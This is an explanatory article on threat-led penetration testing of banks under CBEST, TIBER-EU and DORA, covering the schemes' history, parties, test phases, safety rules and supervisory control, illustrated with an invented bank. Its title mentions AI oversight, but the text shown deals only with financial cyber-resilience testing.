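# Threat-led penetration testing of banks (CBEST, TIBER-EU) and its use as a model for AI oversight

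## What threat-led penetration testing is and where the schemes came from

Threat-led penetration testing stages a serious cyber attack on a bank to find out how well the bank would withstand a real one. Private specialists attack the bank's live computer systems and try to deceive its staff, following scenarios based on intelligence about the criminals or states most likely to target it. The bank's defenders do not know that the attack is a test. A public authority, usually a central bank or financial supervisor, oversees the whole exercise.

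The Bank of England launched its scheme, CBEST, in 2014. The Dutch central bank followed in 2016, and in 2018 the European Central Bank (ECB) published a common European framework, TIBER-EU. Since January 2025 the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms that authorities designate to undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years. In these schemes a public authority directs the tests and private companies do the hacking, an arrangement that could also be a model for overseeing the companies that build advanced AI systems.

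### How it differs from an ordinary penetration test

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into an organisation. The Center for Internet Security describes it as identifying and exploiting weaknesses in an organisation's defences while simulating the aims and actions of an attacker. Exploiting the weaknesses shows what an intruder could do with them, whereas an automated scan only lists possible weaknesses.

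Most conventional penetration tests are narrow. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the EU's detailed rules for threat-led tests. According to its preamble, conventional tests give a useful picture of technical faults, but often of a single system in isolation. Real intruders aren't limited to one system. A thief might ring a bank's helpdesk, talk an employee into resetting a password, read internal manuals for a month and then use a forgotten server to reach the payment system. A test of the payment system alone might find nothing wrong with it, because the weakness lies in a chain of people, procedures and machines, and only a test that follows the whole chain will expose it.

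The G-7 group of large advanced economies (2018) defines threat-led penetration testing as a controlled attempt to compromise an organisation by simulating the methods of real attackers, covering its people, processes and technology. The testers work towards agreed objectives inside the firm's systems, called flags, such as access to the machine that releases large payments. They largely choose how to reach the flags, within a plan, a time limit and the law.

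The scenarios come from research into who would plausibly attack the firm being tested, and how. Testers might imitate a gang that specialises in fraudulent transfers for a bank with a large payments business, or a state that wants to cause disruption for a clearing house.

To make it realistic, the test runs on the live systems that move customers' money, because a laboratory copy would lack the real staff, clutter and alarms. The European Commission lists the risks of this as crashes, denial of service, damage to critical systems, and the loss, alteration or disclosure of data. The test is also covert, because security staff who knew that an attack was coming would be more alert than on a normal working day, which would make them look better prepared than they are. The EU rules tell firms to refer to the test by a code name where possible.

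When the ECB (2018) announced TIBER-EU, it said that a test would show a firm its strengths and weaknesses and would not result in a pass or a fail. The G-7's document presents threat-led tests as a complement to other ways of assessing a firm's security.

### The parties to a test

Five parties take part, and the schemes agree closely on who they are, though their names for them vary.

The **supervisor** is the public authority that orders or oversees the test. Under DORA, it is called the TLPT (threat-led penetration testing) authority. It assigns each test a test manager and at least one alternate to follow the work through every phase.

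A **control team** inside the firm runs the test and keeps it secret. CBEST calls it the Control Group, and older European documents call it the white team. It has to be small, and in the Dutch scheme it typically consisted of the chief information security officer, one expert and a board member. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the 2024 guide for participating firms, usually allows one expert for each system under test and requires the regulator's approval for anyone to join or leave the group. Where an outside company runs important systems for the bank, some of its staff may also have to know about the test.

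The **blue team** is everyone who defends the firm without knowing about the test. Its core is the security staff who watch the network, but it also includes a helpdesk employee who answers a strange call.

The **threat intelligence provider** is a private company that studies who might attack the firm and what those attackers could learn about it from outside. It then writes the scenarios. Under DORA it must always be external to the firm.

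The **testers**, also called the red team, carry out the attack. DORA allows some firms to use their own employees for this in some tests, whereas CBEST requires an independent company. The testers and the intelligence analysts may work for the same company if it keeps the two groups apart. Hielkema and Kleijmeer (2019) explain in *Lessons Learned and Evolving Practices of the TIBER Framework for Resilience Testing* that this separation is needed because testers who write their own scenarios may drift, deliberately or not, towards the techniques they used last time.

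The firm hires and pays both companies, so the supervisor oversees a contract it is not a party to. Much of the design of these schemes follows from that.

### Why bank supervisors took up hacking

Financial supervisors are the public authorities that license and inspect banks and insurers and can order them to change. They have traditionally worried about whether a bank has enough capital to absorb losses and enough cash to meet withdrawals. In *Managing cyber risk*, a speech he gave as an executive director of the Bank of England, Gracie (2014) explained why they should also worry about computer security. The financial sector is an operational network that moves salaries between accounts and settles securities trades through banks, clearing houses and custodians. If one important node stops working, firms that have done nothing wrong cannot pay or be paid.

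Supervisors had long planned for fires, floods and terrorist bombs. Cyber attacks differ, Gracie said, because the attackers adapt. Attackers also face low barriers to entry and can scale up an attack cheaply from any country. A single attack might disable a firm's main and backup sites together, so the firm could not switch to its backup as it would after a fire.

When the Bank of England surveyed the industry on systemic risk in 2013, 24% of respondents cited operational risk, the highest share since the survey began, and within that category they mentioned cyber attack most often. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, responded in June 2013 by recommending that the Treasury and the regulators work with the core of the system on a programme "to improve and test resilience to cyber attack" (Bank of England, *Record of Financial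 Policy Committee Meeting held on 18 June 2013*, 2013). By the autumn the committee was pointing to specific weaknesses, including the system's interconnectedness, its reliance on centralised infrastructure and its sometimes complex legacy IT, according to minutes quoted in Finextra's *Britain's banks told to draw up cyber attack plans*.

### CBEST, from invitation to supervisory tool

The regulators first used a questionnaire to ask the largest banks, investment firms, payment systems, clearing houses and exchanges how they managed cyber risk. The answers let supervisors compare firms, but they were self-assessments, as Gracie acknowledged, and the Bank still needed to know how accurate they were. It developed CBEST to find out, introduced it to the industry in May 2014 and launched it formally on 10 June.

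CBEST differed in two ways from the tests that banks were already buying. According to the Bank of England (2014), it would combine intelligence from government and commercial providers so that testers could copy current attackers. It also set standards for the companies involved, which the Bank developed with CREST, the industry body that accredits security testers, and Digital Shadows, a cyber-intelligence company. In its launch statement, carried by Vigilance Security Magazine, CREST called CBEST the first initiative of its type by any central bank. CREST had an interest in saying so, but the Dutch officials who built the next scheme also describe CBEST as an existing scheme that they learned from.

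Participation was voluntary at first, and Gracie said that he expected significant take-up because of the benefits to firms. The current guide reads differently. It describes CBEST as part of the supervisory toolkit that the Bank shares with the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises how firms treat customers and markets. A firm undergoes a test in one of three circumstances:

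- The regulators ask for one as part of the supervisory cycle, from a list of firms that they agree on regularly.
- The firm asks to do one as part of its own security programme, and the regulator agrees.
- An incident has occurred, and the regulator wants a test to check that the repairs have worked.

The guide uses the word "requests" throughout, and its criteria set neither a size threshold nor a fixed interval between tests. But a bank cannot treat a request from its supervisor lightly, and "voluntary" no longer describes most CBEST tests well. The regulators' discretion over whom to test and when is all that remains of the early approach.

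### The Dutch version

De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, heard about CBEST through an international working group on cyber resilience and consulted the Bank of England. It then built its own scheme, Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming, or TIBER. Hielkema and Kleijmeer, both DNB officials, have written about its history. In February 2016 the Dutch Financial Stability Committee, which includes the central bank, the market conduct authority and the finance ministry, decided to go ahead. Joint work with the industry officially began on 30 June of that year, according to DNB's *TIBER-NL Guide*. A pilot round followed in 2017, with six to nine months for each test, and DNB was one of the institutions tested.

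The testing in DNB's programme closely resembled CBEST, but DNB had a different relationship with the firms. According to Hielkema and Kleijmeer, the British authorities drove their programme as supervisors and wanted institutions to comply. DNB acted as a convener and made participation voluntary, partly to signal trust in firms that already knew one another from a joint crisis-management body.

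If findings led directly to supervisory measures, firms might avoid demanding tests and learn little from easy ones. DNB therefore placed its test team in its central-banking arm, separate from its supervisors. Each firm itself reported the outcome to its supervisor and provided a summary and a repair plan. The supervisor could read the more detailed results only at the firm's premises.

The two officials believe that this trust produced good results. They point out that every institution designated as critical financial infrastructure had been tested by the time they wrote, and that the firms kept investing money and effort in the programme. This shows that the scheme was popular with the firms it tested, but not that the Dutch tests were more daring than the British ones or found more, because the paper doesn't compare them. The worry is still reasonable, and it influenced later law. The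 EU rules strongly encourage authorities to keep test managers from supervising a firm while they are testing it.

### TIBER-EU, the G-7 and DORA

A bank operating in several countries could now face several schemes. On 2 May 2018 the ECB published TIBER-EU, a common framework modelled on the Dutch one, partly so that a firm under several authorities could run one test that they would all recognise. The framework was not binding, so authorities and firms could decide for themselves whether and when to test. It was open to any kind of financial firm and to other sectors.

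In October of that year, the G-7 published its *Fundamental Elements*, a similar but more general guide. It is non-binding and has six headings: scoping and risk management, resourcing, threat intelligence, penetration testing, closure and remediation, and thematic data (anonymised findings common to the sector). The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA) also published industry guidance, *A Framework for Threat-Led Penetration Testing in the Financial Services Industry*, in 2020.

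DORA, which the EU adopted in December 2022, made threat-led penetration testing mandatory. The legislators were partly concerned about cost. Test requirements differed between countries and between parts of the financial industry, so cross-border firms paid twice for similar work and authorities struggled to accept one another's results. Where no requirement existed, weaknesses went undetected.

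The European Union's Article 26, *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), requires designated firms to test the live systems that support their critical or important functions at least every three years. The equivalent term in CBEST is important business services. An authority may ask a firm to test more or less often. After the test, the authority issues an attestation that it met the requirements, which authorities elsewhere in the EU can rely on. The requirement also covers outsourced functions. If testing a supplier, such as a cloud company, might harm its customers outside the financial sector, several financial firms may share one pooled test of it.

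DORA required the three European supervisory authorities to draft the detailed testing rules in accordance with TIBER-EU and in agreement with the ECB. The Commission adopted these rules as Delegated Regulation 2025/1190 on 13 February 2025 and published them on 18 June. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA* (2025), the Eurosystem then adopted DORA's timelines and vocabulary, renamed the white team the control team, and made purple teaming, in which testers and defenders work together, compulsory. TIBER-EU, the voluntary framework on which the rules were based, now serves as a guide to complying with them.

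### Which firms DORA selects

DORA applies to most of the EU's financial sector, but lawmakers expected only a small percentage of firms to pay for threat-led tests. The 2025 rules list the kinds of firm that authorities must designate for testing by default.

| Kind of firm | Designated by default if |
|---|---|
| Banks | Authorities have identified the bank as systemically important, globally or otherwise, or it is part of such an institution |
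| Payment institutions | Payments exceeded €150 billion in each of the previous two calendar years |
| Electronic money institutions | Payments exceeded €150 billion, or electronic money outstanding exceeded €40 billion, in each of those years |
| Central securities depositories, which record who owns securities | Always |
| Central counterparties, or clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller | Always |
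| Electronic trading venues | The venue has the largest national share of turnover in a main class of instrument, in each of those years, or more than 5% of EU turnover |
| Insurers and reinsurers | The firm passes a first set of size thresholds and then one of three higher ones: premiums above €3 billion, technical provisions (money held against claims) above €30 billion, or more than 10% of the national sector's assets |

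The authority may exempt a firm that meets the list's thresholds if the firm's risk profile, or its importance to financial stability, does not justify a test. It may also select a kind of firm that is not on the list, and the Commission mentions crypto-asset companies as an example of newcomers whose importance may grow. In either case the authority weighs the firm's size, its connections to other firms, how easily others could replace its services, and how complex and well defended its systems are.

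Firms outside the list can still volunteer. *Threat Intelligence Based Ethical Red teaming (TIBER)*, from the Dutch central bank (DNB), describes voluntary tests for banks, pension providers and insurers that DNB continues to oversee. DNB's *ART Framework* (2024) sets out a more flexible and less demanding alternative to full TIBER that relies on higher-level threat intelligence.

### Copies in other countries and sectors

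Financial authorities elsewhere adopted the same idea under other names. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority included intelligence-led attack simulation, known as iCAST, in the cyber security programme it began in 2016, and expects it of banks whose inherent risk it rates as medium or high. In Singapore, the Association of Banks published guidelines for "adversarial attack simulation" in 2018, which are not law because they come from an industry association. Saudi Arabia's central bank issued its Financial Entities Ethical Red-Teaming framework in 2019, and Australia's Council of Financial Regulators followed with CORIE in 2020.

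The method has also spread outside finance. In Britain, the communications regulator, Ofcom, runs TBEST for telecoms companies, and GBEST applies the approach to government departments. The Dutch justice minister announced in 2018 that the government would extend TIBER to other critical sectors, and DNB now lists healthcare, telecoms and energy among those that can use it. Part of the motive is to protect the banks themselves, which stop working if the power or telephone network fails, however thoroughly their supervisors test them.

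## How one test runs, from the supervisor's letter to the repair plan

A CBEST test begins with a letter from the supervisor and ends with a list of repairs. The supervisor tracks the repairs until the firm has finished them. The Bank of England's guide for participating firms divides the work into four phases: initiation, threat intelligence, penetration testing and closure. Nearly every step produces a document needed for the next.

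| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | The supervisor's decision to test the firm | A letter to the firm and a first draft of the scope |
| Scoping | The draft scope and the firm's assessment of which systems matter most | A signed scope specification |
| Procurement | Preliminary objectives and the supervisor's standard contract clauses | Contracts with a threat intelligence provider and testers |
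| Targeting | The scope specification and the firm's description of itself | A targeting report on what attackers could learn about the firm |
| Threat scenarios | The targeting report and evidence about real attackers | A threat intelligence report with scenarios, and the testers' draft attack plan |
| Validation workshop | Drafts of both reports and of the attack plan | Final reports and a formal handover to the testers |
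| Attack planning | The scope specification and the final reports | A final attack plan and a plan for managing its risks |
| Attack | The plan, plus any new intelligence | A draft test report |
| Review | The draft report and ratings of the firm's defences | A final test report |
| Remediation | All the findings | A repair plan that the supervisor tracks |

An invented bank, Fernhill Bank, illustrates these steps. Ostler Systems, also invented, maintains the software Fernhill uses to send its customers' payments. Ostler's engineers can connect to the bank's network from their own office to install updates.

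### Agreeing what to attack

In its letter, the supervisor asks the firm to make contact within 40 working days. Meanwhile it starts to draft the scope specification, which defines what the testers will target. At a kick-off meeting, the two sides discuss the aims, the timetable, the secure exchange of documents and the required contract terms. The firm then appoints a coordinator and proposes the members of its control team.

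The scope specification contains three lists. The supervisor proposes the important business services. The control team proposes the main systems behind each service and justifies its choices with an impact assessment. The two sides then agree on the "compromise actions" that the testers should attempt against each system: reading confidential information, altering information so that people can no longer rely on it, or making the system unavailable. A senior executive signs the finished document.

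Under DORA a firm starts from a longer list. It names all its critical or important functions, explains why it has included each one in the test or left it out, and submits all this to the authority for approval. The ECB's updated handbook, *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), gives ten functions as a rule-of-thumb maximum for one firm's test. Testers may attack only a few of these, depending on the intelligence. In November 2025 the ECB published a further guide to using the framework for the mandatory tests of significant banks, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025).

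Scoping and hiring usually overlap, but the test can't move on until the firm has confirmed to the supervisor that it has proper contracts with an accredited intelligence provider and accredited testers. Testers need permission because breaking into computers without it is a crime under Britain's Computer Misuse Act. If a supplier runs a system, the bank may not be able to give permission by itself. The ECB recommends that firms make sure their contracts with technology suppliers allow testing on the suppliers' infrastructure.

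At Fernhill, the supervisor names one service, sending customers' payments. The control team proposes two systems behind it: the payment hub, a program that queues and releases payments, and the connection that Ostler uses to maintain the hub. The supervisor and the control team agree that the testers should try to release a payment that nobody at the bank has authorised, and to gain access that would let them shut the hub down. A manager from Ostler joins the control team, and everyone involved starts calling the bank "Larch" in their emails.

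### Working out who would attack

The firm tells the intelligence provider about its structure, its suppliers, the systems in scope and any recent attacks. Security specialists call this a grey-box approach. In a black-box approach, the outsiders begin with no inside knowledge. The provider needs the firm's help because real attackers may have months to gather this information, while the provider has less time and must stay within the law. Knowledge of a bank's internal network is among the hardest things to gain by lawful and ethical means.

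The provider first studies the firm as a target. It gathers information that the firm has published or that has leaked by accident, and looks for exposed computers and careless procedures that an attacker could use. It avoids touching the firm's own systems as far as possible, since that could alert the security staff before the attack begins. The results go into the targeting report.

If this work turns up a serious weakness or an imminent threat, the provider must tell the control team at once, and the team may repair the weakness straight away. Even after a repair, the testers can still simulate the weakness during the attack, so they don't lose that way in.

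For the threat intelligence report, the provider ranks the likely attackers, profiles the most dangerous ones and writes the scenarios. Each scenario sets out an attacker's aim, target, motives, methods and stages. The scenarios are fictional, but the provider models them on real attacks and favours probable attacks over those that are only theoretically possible. It must always consider an attack by a dishonest employee and an attack through a supplier, whether or not the test includes them.

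Under DORA, the leader of the control team must pick at least three scenarios. At least one must threaten the availability of a service, one the integrity of data and one the confidentiality of information. At most one may depart from the evidence about known attackers and explore a threat the firm might face in future. The ECB calls this "scenario-X".

Fernhill's provider notices that Ostler names the bank as a customer on its website, and that a criminal gang has recently entered several companies through their software suppliers. It writes three scenarios:

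- The gang enters through Ostler and steals money.
- A dishonest member of the payments staff does the same from inside.
- A state-backed group gets in and tries to stop payments altogether.

The supervisor then runs a three-hour validation workshop on the drafts, which its staff have had at least a week to read. The provider presents its two reports, and the testers present a draft attack plan with start and stop dates, safety measures and a procedure for raising the alarm if something goes wrong. The reports become final only after the provider has worked in the supervisor's comments. The testers then take over responsibility from the provider, though the provider stays available and may supply new intelligence during the attack.

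### The golden thread

The Bank of England calls the link between the intelligence and the attack the "golden thread". The testers' plan must explicitly link every step to a scenario in the intelligence report and to a system in the scope specification, and through that system to an important business service.

Fernhill's payment service is in scope because customers would suffer if the bank sent payments wrongly or not at all. A gang that robs companies through their suppliers would want to control the payment hub, which the service depends on, and would most likely get in through Ostler's connection. The testers will start from that connection, and each later step should bring them closer to releasing an unauthorised payment. When they suggest also copying the marketing department's customer database, nobody can connect this with a scenario, so it comes out of the plan.

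The thread lets security staff tell the board which service a fault endangers and who might plausibly exploit it, which helps when they ask for money to fix it. Without it, testers might attack whatever was easiest or most familiar to them, and the bank would get a list of technical faults with no obvious bearing on its business.

The links needn't be one-to-one. When several scenarios start the same way, the testers may carry out the shared steps once and then move on to different targets.

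A weakness of this method is that if the provider has overlooked a type of attacker, no step in the plan will represent it. The Bank of England encourages firms to treat promising routes outside the scope as candidates for later tests, and DORA's allowance for one speculative scenario may also help. Neither fully solves the problem, but a test that wasn't based on the provider's intelligence would also miss things, and it would leave no record of why the testers chose their routes.

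### The attack

CBEST testers attack live systems unless there are legal or ethical obstacles. A copy would probably lack the real system's connections, as well as its staff and alarms. Testing a copy of Fernhill's payment hub could reveal faults in the hub, but not that an engineer at another company can reach it or that a clerk in another department can see it. The ECB lets testers enter through any part of the firm's computer infrastructure, even though their objectives are only in the systems behind the critical functions.

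In CBEST, these objectives, called flags, come from the attackers' goals in the scenarios. In TIBER-EU, the control team should set at least one flag for each system in scope, tied to confidentiality, integrity or availability. The flags define for everyone what counts as success and where the testers stop.

For each step, the testers' plan lists the prerequisites, the flag, the expected result, the help they might need and the time they expect to take. If an approach fails, the testers should look for another, as a real attacker would, but they need approval to change the plan itself. They report progress to the control team and the supervisor, usually once a week, and the ECB highly recommends daily contact as well.

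Testers often have too little time to get through a bank's defences, and sometimes the defences are good. If the test ended there, the bank would learn nothing about the systems behind them. With the supervisor's agreement, the control team can therefore give the testers a **leg-up**, such as an employee's account or information about a system, to reach the next stage. The attack plan lists possible leg-ups in advance, with deadlines under DORA, so that the control team can prepare them and hand them over without attracting attention. The ECB advises against leg-ups that give direct access to a flag or switch off security controls.

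A leg-up changes what a result means. If testers reach the payment hub with a borrowed account, the bank learns what an intruder could do with that account, but not whether an outsider could have obtained it. The testers have to record each leg-up in their report, and anyone reading the list of captured flags should also read the list of leg-ups.

The supplier scenario at Fernhill depends on such help from the beginning. With the agreement of Ostler's manager, the testers receive a real Ostler laptop and a real engineer's account. The test will therefore show what happens after a supplier loses control of its equipment, but not how easily a supplier could lose it.

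By the fourth week the testers have moved from Ostler's connection into the bank's office network. They then try for a month to reach the payment hub and fail. When the deadline in the plan passes, the control team, with the supervisor's agreement, gives them the account of a payments employee who can view payments but not create them. Through that account they find an old administrator account that nobody has closed, and they use it to release a £1 payment to an account Fernhill opened for the purpose. Later they reach the controls that would shut the hub down, take a screenshot and stop there.

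### Keeping the secret

Keeping the test secret takes constant work because the staff most likely to notice it are those whose job is to detect intruders. The Bank of England wants the control team to include senior people at the top of the chain through which staff report security incidents, so that alarms reach someone who knows about the test. The test's code name must be unrelated to the firm's name. Assessors rate the firm's own threat intelligence staff only after the attack is over, because an assessor's questions might reveal the test.

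A test can still continue after defenders notice something. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) describes two simple responses. The control team can explain the alarm with a cover story, such as a small local penetration test, or order the testers to pause until the defenders have calmed down. According to the ECB, a common mistake is to resume with methods the defenders have already caught.

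In the second week of the Fernhill test, a security analyst sees an Ostler engineer's account in use late at night and raises an alarm. The control team tells him that the bank has booked a small test of supplier connections. The testers wait eight days and return by a different route.

If the secret is beyond saving, the two teams may have to switch to purple teaming. During the attack phase DORA allows only a limited form of it, as a last resort in exceptional circumstances and with the authority's prior approval. It can take several forms:

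- In catch-and-release, the defenders report each sign of an intruder to the testers, who confirm whether it is theirs. The defenders then release the blocked account or machine, and the attack continues.
- In a war game, the defenders know the flags and try to protect them while the testers try to reach them.
- In a collaborative proof of concept, the two teams show that a weakness is real without exploiting it fully, for example by using dummy data.

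There are other reasons for switching besides lost secrecy. A real attack might begin during the test, and the defenders must then be able to tell the real intruders from the hired ones. The defenders might be about to do something drastic, such as disconnect a critical system, that would make sense against criminals but cause needless damage in a test. They might already have called the police or the intelligence services, in which case the ECB wants the test halted immediately. Its advice draws on experience from numerous earlier tests, but it presents these situations as possibilities and doesn't say how often they have occurred.

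The control team tries to prevent such calls. In a real attack, the bank might have to contact the police, the national incident response team or other banks. Under TIBER-EU, the control team plans in advance how to hold back the steps that would be mandatory in a real emergency. As a result, the test shows how well staff detect and contain an intruder, but much less about how the bank would deal with outside organizations in a crisis.

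### Preventing harm

The firm is responsible for what happens on its systems, so most of the safety rules apply to its control team. Before the attack, the team assesses the risks and how to manage each one, and it updates the assessment as the plan develops. DORA lists the risks the team must consider. Testers, or defenders reacting to them, might interrupt a critical activity or corrupt data. Outsiders will see sensitive information, an incident may escalate into a crisis, and the clean-up may be incomplete. The test may also affect the financial sector beyond the firm. The ECB expects firms to check before testing that they have working backups and can restore the systems in scope.

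In CBEST, the control team can temporarily halt the attack at any time if it fears damage to a system or disruption to an important business service. Under TIBER-EU, it can also order a complete halt. The team needs to know what the testers are doing to use this power well, which is one reason for the frequent progress meetings. The testers also prepare their own risk plan and advance in stages, which provide natural points to pause.

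The European Commission's rules ban certain actions outright. Neither the testers nor the intelligence provider may:

- destroy equipment without authorisation
- change information or systems in an uncontrolled way
- deliberately interrupt a critical or important function
- bring systems into the test that are outside its scope without authorisation
- disclose the results without authorisation.

The ECB also wants contracts to prohibit blackmail, bribery and threats against employees. Both companies must carry professional indemnity insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. This insurance compensates the firm afterwards but does not keep the payment system running during the test.

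When the attack is over, the testers must remove the backdoors and malware they installed, shut down the channels they used to control the malware, securely delete the passwords they collected and tell the firm which accounts they took over. They also need what the rules call scope and date kill switches, which presumably disable their tools outside the agreed systems or after the agreed dates. Backups made during the attack need attention too, since restoring one even a year later could bring back the testers' tools.

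According to the ECB, the clean-up should ideally wait until the testers and defenders have replayed the attack together, which may be up to ten weeks after the attack ends. Leaving the traces in place makes the replay more informative, but some of the testers' alterations could then remain in a working bank for another two months. The firm therefore needs to know exactly what those alterations are.

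The test report is also a risk, because criminals could use it to attack the bank. CBEST firms remove personal data and technical details such as server names before the supervisor receives the report.

### Replay, review and repair

Under DORA, the leader of the control team tells the defenders about the test once the attack phase has ended. The testers have four weeks to write their report, which covers the routes that worked and those that didn't, the flags they captured and the leg-ups they received. The defenders then write their own report, due within ten weeks of the end of the attack. In it they list what they detected at each step of the attack, with the matching log entries, and assess the testers' findings.

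With both accounts available, the two teams replay the attack step by step. The ECB distinguishes several ways in which a defence can fail, and the differences matter for the repair:

- The testers' action left no trace in the defenders' logs.
- It left a trace, but the defenders didn't recognise it as malicious.
- It set off an alert, but somebody misjudged the alert.
- The defenders responded, but the response didn't work.
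- The response closed that route, but the testers reached their objective anyway.

A bank with no logs needs better monitoring, but if staff dismissed the alert, the bank may already have all the equipment it needs, and buying more would waste money.

A further purple teaming exercise is compulsory within the same ten weeks. It covers subjects the attack left open, such as a scenario the testers ran out of time for. It can be a tabletop discussion, which lets senior managers take part, or further work on live systems. Because the defenders now know about the test, the two teams can explore riskier methods than the testers could have used in secret.

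In the steps that the Bank of England sets out for CBEST, the testers interview the defenders after the attack instead of replaying it with them. The testers also rate the firm's ability to detect and respond to intruders, and the intelligence provider rates the firm's own threat intelligence work. The draft test report and the testers' rating are generally due within two weeks of the end of the attack. All the parties then meet for a review workshop, where the testers explain how far they got in each scenario and what else they might have achieved with more time and money. The supervisor's staff also check that the attack covered the agreed scope.

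The firm then drafts its repair plan, discusses it with the supervisor and takes the supervisor's feedback into account. CBEST has no pass mark, so the plan is the main practical result of the test. Under DORA, the plan must describe each shortcoming and its root cause, the proposed remedy, its priority and expected completion, and the staff responsible. It must also state the risk of leaving the shortcoming unfixed and, where relevant, the risk of the repair itself, since changing a payment system can break it.

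At Fernhill the replay shows that the security software flagged the testers' second entry through Ostler's connection, but a night-shift analyst assumed it was part of the small test he had heard about. The review lists the cover story as a possible cause of his mistake. Ostler's connection clearly reached far more of the network than its engineers needed, and the old administrator account should have been closed years ago. The bank agrees to restrict the connection within three months and to close unused accounts within one. It also checks its other suppliers' connections, which the testers never touched, because the Bank of England expects firms to apply the lessons beyond the test's scope.

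The supervisor then tracks the repairs, typically for six to twelve months or longer. The firm sends updates and officially confirms when each action is complete. The supervisor also holds a debrief with the intelligence provider and the testers to ask how the process could improve.

### How long it takes

CBEST's four phases take about 6, 10, 14 and 4 weeks, a total of 34 weeks or just under eight months, but the Bank of England says a test takes around 9 to 12 months on average. It warns firms not to treat the phase figures as a fixed plan, and says that slow procurement, the availability of providers and the nature of the repair plan affect the timing. The opening letter could account for part of the gap, because a firm that took all 40 working days to reply would use eight weeks, more than the six estimated for the whole initiation phase.

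| Phase | CBEST | DORA rules and TIBER-EU handbook |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | About 6 weeks | Up to 6 months |
| Intelligence and scenarios | About 10 weeks, including a draft attack plan | About 4 weeks in the DORA rules; 4 to 6 in the handbook |
| Attack plan | Finished during the next phase | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Attack | About 14 weeks, including final planning, ratings and review | At least 12 weeks of active attack |
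| Closure | About 4 weeks | 18 weeks or more |

CBEST's ten weeks for intelligence include the validation workshop and a draft of the attack plan, so the phase seems more than twice as long as DORA's. The TIBER-EU handbook allows four to six weeks for intelligence and two to three for the attack plan, or six to nine in total, which makes the difference fairly small.

A CBEST attack that kept to the 14-week estimate would probably be shorter than DORA permits. The 14 weeks cover the final plan, the attack, the ratings and the review workshop, while DORA's 12-week minimum covers only the active attack. The Bank of England does tell control teams to plan for a longer period if the scope needs it, and to consider an extension if the testers haven't carried out all the scenarios.

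A DORA test could easily last longer overall than a CBEST test. A firm that took all the time allowed for preparation, ran the shortest permitted attack and used the full 18 weeks at the end would need 62 to 65 weeks, or about 14 or 15 months. That is around two-fifths of the usual three years between tests.

### What the test can't imitate

Twelve weeks is long for a commercial security test but short by the standards of a state intelligence service. Real attackers can prepare for months, study a bank's internal programs and wait for a careless moment. The schemes partly make up for the shorter time by giving the testers information and leg-ups. In CBEST, the testers also give an opinion on what they could have done with more time. That opinion may well be right, but it is untested, and the testers' company might be selling the next test.

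Destructive attacks are harder still to imitate, because the safety rules forbid testers to encrypt a bank's files, as criminals do, or wipe its computers, as a hostile state might. The control team may let testers reach the point from which they could launch such an attack and stop there, as they do with Fernhill's payment hub. The Bank of England concedes that this has less impact than a full test. Fernhill doesn't learn whether its staff could restore the hub from backups, how long that would take, or whether customers would wait an hour or a week for their wages. Firms can study those questions in separate exercises, and TIBER-EU suggests a business continuity exercise as one possible subject for the closing purple teaming.

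Some attacks from outside may also fall beyond the scope of a CBEST test. The Bank of England gives as examples physical attacks and distributed denial of service, in which attackers flood a system with traffic until it stops responding. TIBER-EU is more permissive about physical attacks. It allows testers to try to enter a building or plant a device there if the firm has formally consented and they stay within the law.

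Testers also can't use methods that law or ethics forbid. They may trick an employee with a false email or phone call, within limits that the attack plan must set out, but they can't bribe him or threaten his family. A real gang could do either, and for some banks that may be the easiest way in. The closest a test can come is the dishonest-employee scenario, in which the control team gives the testers an employee's account and access rights. Fernhill can learn from this what a corrupt clerk could steal, but not which of its clerks would take a bribe.

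## How the supervisor stays in control while others do the testing

The supervisor controls a threat-led test through the decisions that the bank can't make without it, and through documents and meetings that let it follow the work. The number of these decisions depends on the scheme.

Britain has a second scheme alongside CBEST in which the supervisor keeps very little control. STAR-FS (Simulated Targeted Attack and Response for the Finance Sector) is for firms whose failure would not threaten the financial system. According to the Bank of England's *STAR-FS UK Implementation Guide* (2024), it copies the CBEST method but lets firms manage the tests themselves and report to the regulators afterwards.

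| Decision | CBEST | DORA | STAR-FS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether and when to test | Supervisor decides | Supervisor notifies the firm, usually every three years | Firm decides and tells the supervisor |
| Scope | Supervisor names the services, firm proposes the systems, both accept the result | Firm proposes, its board and the supervisor approve | Firm decides, supervisor may comment |
| Intelligence provider and testers | Firm chooses accredited companies and consults the supervisor | Firm chooses, supervisor can block the contract | Firm chooses accredited companies |
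| Scenarios | Supervisor agrees them at the validation workshop | Control team's leader selects them, supervisor approves the intelligence report | Firm accepts them |
| Attack plan | Supervisor comments on the draft, control team accepts the final version | Control team and supervisor both approve | Firm accepts it |
| Leg-ups | Supervisor must agree | Supervisor approves the planned ones with the attack plan, and any additions later | Firm and testers agree between themselves |
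| Halting the attack | Control team | Control team's leader | Firm |
| Test report | Control team accepts it, supervisor reviews it | Supervisor checks that it is complete and approves a summary | Firm accepts it and may add caveats |
| Repair plan | Supervisor accepts it and tracks the repairs | Firm submits it to the supervisor | Firm writes it, supervisor tracks the repairs |

### CBEST's responsibility matrix

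The Bank of England divides a CBEST test into 40 tasks and sets out in a matrix who is responsible for each, who is accountable, and who must be consulted or informed. In ordinary management usage, the responsible party does the work, the accountable party answers for the result, those consulted can influence a decision, and those informed are only told about it.

The supervisor is responsible for 14 of the 40 tasks, most of them at the beginning or end of the test or between phases. It decides that the firm will undergo a test, leads the kick-off meeting and the validation and review workshops, accepts the repair plan and tracks the repairs. The other parties consult it on seven more tasks, including the choice of companies, the draft attack plan and the attack itself. They only have to keep it informed about the remaining 19.

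The final attack plan is one of the 19. The testers write it, the control team accepts it and the supervisor receives a copy. The plan determines what will happen to a live payment system, and the supervisor still has some control over it because it agreed the scenarios at the validation workshop and the golden thread links every step in the plan to one of them. The supervisor gives up a veto over technique, such as which employee the testers email first or which program they use to take over a machine.

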